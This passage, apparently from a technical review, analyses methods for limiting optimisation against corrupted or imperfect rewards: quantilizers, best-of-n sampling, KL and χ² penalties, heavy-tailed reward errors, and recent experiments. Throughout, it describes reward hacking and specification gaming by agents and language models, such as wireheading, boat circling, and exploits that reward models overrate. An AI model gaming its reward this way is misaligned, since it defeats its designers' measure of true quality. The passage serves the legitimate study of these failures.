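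These averages don't show how much the outcome can vary. The robot draws a room only once, and one time in three it settles in the shower and earns no true reward from then on. Drawing a new room every day would make its true reward steadier without changing the average, but the robot would almost certainly visit the shower eventually, which is worse if a single visit can do lasting damage.

The benefit of randomness is easier to see if the faulty sensor could be in any one room. The table gives the regret per step, assuming the room with the false reading is worth 0 and the other readings are right.

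| Robot's choice | Shower sensor wrong | Kitchen sensor wrong | Living room sensor wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Living room | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the three at random | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Any fixed choice of room is worth nothing in at least one possible house, but the three rooms can't all be worthless in the same house because only one sensor may be wrong.

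Randomness would not help if the fault were unrelated to the robot's preferred room. Suppose each of the five sensors is equally likely to be the broken one, whatever it reads, and a room with a broken sensor is worth 0. Going to the shower then yields 0.8 on average, while choosing randomly among the three rooms yields only 0.64. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few unlucky orderings. Shuffling a list first does not help if the list is already in random order. It does help if the unlucky orderings are common in practice or if someone supplies them on purpose. Reward corruption resembles the deliberate case because a maximiser seeks out inflated readings.

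### Softmax and ε-greedy choices

Many ordinary learning algorithms already act partly at random. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action it thinks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. A *softmax* agent takes every action with some probability, favouring those with higher estimated values. Neither has the quantilizing agent's guarantee.

Everitt and colleagues show this with the example in which one action leads to state 1 and all the others lead to state 2. Suppose there are ten actions, state 1 has an observed and true reward of 0.99, and state 2 has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An ε-greedy agent that acts randomly one time in ten reaches state 1 on only 1 percent of its steps. A softmax agent reaches it at most 10 percent of the time, however random it is, because nine of the ten actions lead to state 2 and have a slightly higher observed reward. The quantilizing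 agent chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the ten actions, so it gets state 1 half the time and its expected true reward is about 0.5.

Taylor's quantilizer would also fail here if its base distribution were uniform over actions. Nine-tenths of that distribution leads to the corrupt state even before selection, so limiting each action's probability to 1/p times its base probability gives no protection.

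Softmax has a further weakness even when the base is good. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* compares agents that maximise a score minus a penalty for departing from a base distribution. If the penalty is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of P(a)/B(a) over the agent's own choices, the best policy is a softmax:

P(a) is proportional to B(a) × e^(score/τ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty depends on the *largest* value of P(a)/B(a), the best policy is a quantilizer. An average can stay moderate while one rare option becomes hundreds of times as likely. Suppose a harmful option has a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and a score of 10, all the other options score 0, and τ = 1. Softmax picks the harmful option 96 percent of the time, and a quantilizer with p = 0.1 picks it 1 percent of the time. If scores can only lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do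 in a CRMDP, softmax does have a limit, since it can't multiply any probability by more than e^(1/τ).

### When the agent cannot stay in one state

Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by staying in one state, so the obvious extension is to sample among policies with high observed reward instead of among states. This can fail badly if a single corrupt state is easy to reach and leave, because many policies will pass through it and nearly all the high-scoring ones may get their reward there. Choosing among those policies at random would then rarely avoid the corrupt state.

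The general agent of Everitt and colleagues therefore ensures that the policies it samples get their reward from different states. It applies to environments in which every fixed policy settles into a long-run pattern that does not depend on the starting state. If a policy spends a share d(s) of its time in state s in the long run, that state contributes d(s) × R̂(s) to the average observed reward. A set of m states *supports* the policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/m, so that together they contribute at least δ.

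For example, if a policy divides its time equally among four states with observed rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the second and fourth states contribute 1/4 each. Together, these two states support the policy at δ = 0.5.

The agent does the following:

1. It estimates the long-run behaviour and observed reward of every fixed policy.
2. It chooses policies whose supporting sets do not overlap, so that the sets cover as many states as possible between them.
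3. It picks one of the covered states at random.
4. It follows the policy that this state supports.

A policy with a larger supporting set is more likely to be chosen, which makes sense because one corrupt state costs it a smaller share of its reward. Suppose δ = 0.5, one policy has eight supporting states and another has two. The agent follows the first with probability 0.8. If one of the eight states is corrupt, the first policy still earns at least 0.5 × 7/8 and the second at least 0.5, for an average of 0.45. If the corrupt state is one of the two instead, the average is at least 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25, again 0.45. The position of the error doesn't matter, and the same calculation for any number of sets gives Theorem 28:

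long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|),

where S^δ now means all the covered states. This is the earlier bound without the assumption that high rewards are plentiful.

The bound is often weak. If an agent must travel nine unrewarded steps for each step it spends in a rewarding state, its average reward is at most 0.1, so δ can't exceed 0.1 and the bound is at least 0.9. Part of this weakness is an artefact, because the theorem compares the agent with a policy that gets a reward of 1 at every step, which no policy could do in such an environment. Everitt and colleagues stress that the bound still stays below 1.

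They don't intend anyone to run the general agent. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that always take the same action on the same tile, and the agent's first step requires an estimate of each. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later gave an efficient algorithm for a related form of quantilization, in which hidden costs enter as an extra term in the reward.

Everitt and colleagues also speculate about their opening examples. The boat scored about 20 percent more by circling than by racing, so an agent that gave up roughly that much score could choose from many winning policies. Its chance of racing would then depend on how many winning policies there are relative to the many ways of circling, which nobody has counted. Wireheading probably yields much more observed reward than normal behaviour, so the agent would have to give up more of it to include honest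 policies. But wireheading may require a long and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case few policies would do it and a random choice would rarely select one.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version of the agent on the grid where Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. They used one, two or four goal tiles and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last is the value recommended in Theorem 23 for one corrupt tile in 25.

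All three thresholds should give the same result. The observed reward on empty tiles is 0.1, so each threshold selects exactly the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. With g goal tiles, the agent should settle on a goal tile with probability g/(g + 1) and earn 0.9 there. The table compares this prediction with the average true reward over 100 runs, with standard deviations between runs after the ±.

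| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the definition | 0.45 ± 0.45 | 0.60 ± 0.42 | 0.72 ± 0.36 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
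| ε-greedy Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results agree fairly well with the prediction. Averages over 100 runs should vary by about 0.04, and only the 0.504 differs from the prediction by more than twice that. The quantilizing agents earned many times as much true reward as either kind of Q-learning, while their observed reward was similar to that of the ε-greedy version. An agent that makes a single draw should produce a wide spread like this one, with most runs ending near 0.9 or near 0 and hardly any near the average.

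The results with one goal tile do not fit the prediction. The agent should choose between two tiles with equal probability, yet at δ = 0.8 it earned only 0.049, about nine standard errors too low, and the figure at δ = 0.5 is also far too low. The paper notes that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles but doesn't explain why the threshold matters at all.

The sparse rewards on this grid can't explain the average of 0.049 either. They break Assumption 14, so the theorem's lower bound of 0.64 on the true reward doesn't apply, and 0.45 wouldn't contradict it. But the lower bound from an earlier step of the proof, δ(1 − q/|S^δ|), doesn't depend on that assumption. With δ = 0.8 and one corrupt tile out of two, it is 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. That average is therefore too low for the agent as the paper defines it, and the most likely explanation is that the program behaved differently from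 the definition.

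## Limiting optimisation in practice: from quantilizers to best-of-n sampling

Everitt and colleagues designed their general agent to prove a result rather than for practical use. Later researchers applied limited optimisation in ways that need less computation. Some researchers trained agents to imitate the better demonstrations in a set recorded from humans. For language models, the usual method is to sample several answers and return the one with the highest score.

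### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranked recordings of people playing simple games by observed reward, kept the top fraction p, and trained a network to imitate them. In each game, a maximiser could exploit the observed reward.

| Game | Observed reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
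| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | −1 for every step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three games. Only the Hopper quantilizer with p = 0.01 clearly beat imitation of all the recordings, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the comparison with the maximisers.

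Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets the guarantee's condition that the hidden part of the reward is never positive, so it should have been the best case. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a sample only approximates one. Carey had 380 pinball recordings, so the top tenth contained just 38. A smaller p didn't reliably raise even the observed reward in pinball, which suggests that the network failed to learn what made the best recordings better.

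### Quantilization over many steps

If designers know the whole MDP and have a base policy they trust, they can compute a hedge directly instead of imitating recordings. Suppose they know only that the base policy incurs an expected hidden penalty of at most k. In the worst case, all of this penalty lies on whichever state and action the new policy visits most often relative to the base policy. The designers should therefore maximise

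expected observed reward − k × (largest ratio of the new policy's visits to the base policy's visits).

This depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Making the policy depend on history therefore doesn't improve it, and linear programming can find the best policy.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* proves similar properties for its *quantilal* policy, which can ignore its history and, with ordinary discounting, can also follow the same rule at every step. On the grid with 25 tiles and five actions, a policy that does both consists of 125 probabilities. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed that an algorithm can find a quantilal policy exactly in polynomial time, so the time needed grows only as a power of the problem's size. However, the algorithm needs a complete table of states and transitions, which nobody has for a language model.

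### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimiser?

One objection is that a quantilizer is no safer than a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/p) bits. If p = 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits. Among 1,024 strategies drawn from the base distribution, on average one is in the top 1/1,024, and ten bits are enough to identify it. An optimiser with slightly more than ten bits can therefore match the quantilizer's measured reward. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that ten bits can describe has a probability of very roughly 1/1,024, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller p can match the optimiser. AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were generally not satisfied with it, so by this argument quantilizers fail too.

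The equivalence holds for measured reward, but the quantilizer's guarantee is about harm. If a harmful strategy is available to the optimiser and scores highest, the optimiser picks it every time. If a person would choose that strategy once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with p = 1/1,024 picks it at most about once in a million. The second half of the argument also assumes a base distribution that favours short descriptions. "Build a maximiser" has a short description, so such a distribution would be dangerous even before any optimisation. The objection does show that a quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution, not from the small number of bits.

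### How safe is the base distribution?

Carey argues that if good teachers leave something out of the reward, they should show it in their demonstrations. For example, a driving instructor might not mention pedestrians but will avoid hitting them.

This doesn't answer the objection that unseen benefits may be masking unseen harm in the base distribution. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden effect of an action can be worth at most c. If the average hidden effect under the base is at least −k, the average in the top fraction p is at least

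−k/p − c(1 − p)/p.

The second term covers the case where every discarded action had the maximum benefit c, which would have hidden harm among the actions the quantilizer kept. At p = 0.01, this term lowers the guarantee by 99c, so even modest unseen benefits can make the guarantee useless.

The usual reply is to use quantilizers only for limited tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, the reward and demonstrations cover everything important, and the task doesn't put large unseen benefits at risk. Observed reward must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. It is still unclear how many valuable tasks meet these conditions.

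### Best-of-n sampling

A language model already provides a base distribution, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model generates n answers, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n sampling can return an answer only if the model writes it in one of n attempts, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single attempt. The same limit applies to any kind of answer. If an exploit occurs in 1 in 10,000 of the base model's answers, it appears in at most 1 in 100 returned answers at n = 100, even if the reward model always gives it the highest score. A quantilizer with p = 1/100 has the same limit.

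To get closer to a true quantilizer, a designer could draw 1,000 answers and return one of the top ten at random. As with best-of-100 sampling, no answer becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The returned answer ranks on average at the 99.45th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100, which is a small improvement for ten times as much computation.

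The limit gives little protection if exploits are already common. If 5 percent of the base answers are exploits and these get the highest scores, best-of-100 returns an exploit more than 99 percent of the time.

### What an average penalty allows

Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually penalises KL divergence from the base model. Because KL divergence is an average, it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a single answer can become. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1, so it counts large increases much more heavily.

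The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to permit best-of-100 sampling. The last column gives the highest rate at which a model within that limit could produce an exploit that appears in 1 of 10,000 of the base model's answers.

| What the designers limit | Value for best-of-100 | Highest possible exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 100-fold | 1% |
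| χ² divergence | 49 | 7% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 47% |

A KL penalty doesn't push a model towards these worst cases. How much a model can gain from them depends on the size of the reward errors.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the observed reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the base model's observed rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average observed reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

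The policy makes rewards above a very high threshold t slightly more common. If they occur with probability 10/t, they add about 10 to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
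|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less divergence as t rises. Nearly all the model's answers stay the same, so if the extreme rewards come from errors, the true reward hardly changes.

Heavy tails also make quantilization less useful. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that samples from the base model's answers with an observed reward above a threshold. If the errors in the observed reward are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. The limit on harm still holds, but the agent gains nothing by selecting. If the errors are independent and have a light enough tail, the average true reward keeps rising with the threshold, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

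Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, but only for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1. An observed reward of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a middling answer with a large error. True reward therefore can't rise much above 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

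The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. They used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence for 1 percent of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails. Earlier experiments still found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true quality, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality.

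Designers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by using a bounded reward, such as the rewards between 0 and 1 in a CRMDP. But bounding can introduce its own error. For instance, if a trading program gets the same bounded reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, it has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

### Rewards that correlate under the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace assumptions about tails with one about correlation. Designers usually choose a reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. An agent that controls some of the cars can break this correlation by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves faster while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

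Let r be the correlation between observed and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in observed reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

For a quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/p − 1. Suppose r = 0.8 and the observed rewards are normally distributed. Sampling from the top quarter raises observed reward by 1.27 and gives a χ² of 3, so true reward rises by at least 0.29. Sampling from the top tenth raises observed reward by 1.76, but χ² is now 9 and the lower bound on the change in true reward is slightly below zero, so a fairly good correlation justifies only mild selection.

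In tasks with many steps, the divergence has to cover the states the agent visits as well as its actions. In one of their tasks, the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the observed reward puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in each action, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for four of their tasks.

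| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

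In the insulin task, most of the improvement came from including the states in the penalty, since a χ² penalty on actions alone did no better than the base policy. For a language model that writes a single answer, including them makes no difference. There, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which designers can't identify without measuring true reward.

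### True reward that rises and then falls

With best-of-n sampling, designers have to choose n. Suppose a share b of base answers are exploits that get the highest scores but are worth 0, and every other answer is worth its percentile rank, from 0 to 1. The average true reward is then

n/(n + 1) × (1 − b)^(n + 1).

| n | Exploits in 5% of base answers | Exploits in 0.01% of base answers |
|---|---|---|
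| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.37 |

The best n is about 1/√b, which is 4 in the first case and 100 in the second. The best threshold for the 2017 quantilizing agent contains a similar square root.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that such a curve of average true reward against n either moves in one direction throughout or has a single peak or trough. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows true reward to rise at every n.

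Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It takes a sample of answers with both observed and true scores and converts the observed scores to percentile ranks u. It then finds the n at which the average of

true reward × (1/n + ln u)

over best-of-n answers is zero, because this average is the slope of the curve. In the example with 5 percent exploits, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to 4. The true scores might come from a stronger model or a reward model that is too expensive to run on every answer. HedgeTune therefore needs a second source of reward, but only once, for calibration.

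The algorithm can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The n-fold limit still applies, but designers can adjust how strongly the method favours high scores without changing n. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between observed and true reward for the top 5 percent. Once n reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

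They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores counted as the true reward, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak without the later decline. In runs where the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout, the best setting ignored the small model's scores and sampled from the base model.

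### Pessimistic best-of-n

A single choice of n treats all high-scoring answers alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. The network's error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward and choose the answer with the highest result.

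They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the best n and at n = 512. The small network had trained only on answers to school mathematics problems.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
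| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n. On the two harder sets, however, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so a bad reward model still worsened the results when it was part of a weighted combination.

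Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the required format for the final number, which typical answers generally followed. A more accurate predictor gave worse results, apparently because it could also predict the features of unusual answers. The method would also miss an exploit that the base model already produces often, since the network would learn to treat it as typical.

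### When training changes the base

All these limits are relative to a base model, and they multiply if training changes that model. Suppose designers train a model to imitate its own best-of-100 answers, then apply best-of-100 to the new model. An exploit that appears in 1 of 10,000 original answers could appear in 1 of 100 after the first round and 63 of 100 after the second, although each round stays within the hundredfold limit.

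Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that staying close to the base model in one stage of training can make exploitation worse in the next. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of preferences, at three values of a parameter β. A higher β kept the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further against a group of three reward models and measured its true accuracy on school mathematics. Their damage score adds up the amounts by which observed reward outpaced accuracy, with both measured relative to their starting values. It was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

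This is weak evidence. They report no repeat runs, and three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. For most of training, observed reward lagged behind accuracy relative to their starting values, and the damage score excludes those periods. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the starting reward was close to zero, which made the ratio unstable.

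The proposed explanation is doubtful too. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the measured randomness of the answers was almost the same at all three settings, and the proof in the appendix implies that it should increase with β. A higher β also strengthened the penalty during the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. A fairer test would vary β in the first stage while keeping the second-stage penalty fixed, with several runs at each setting.
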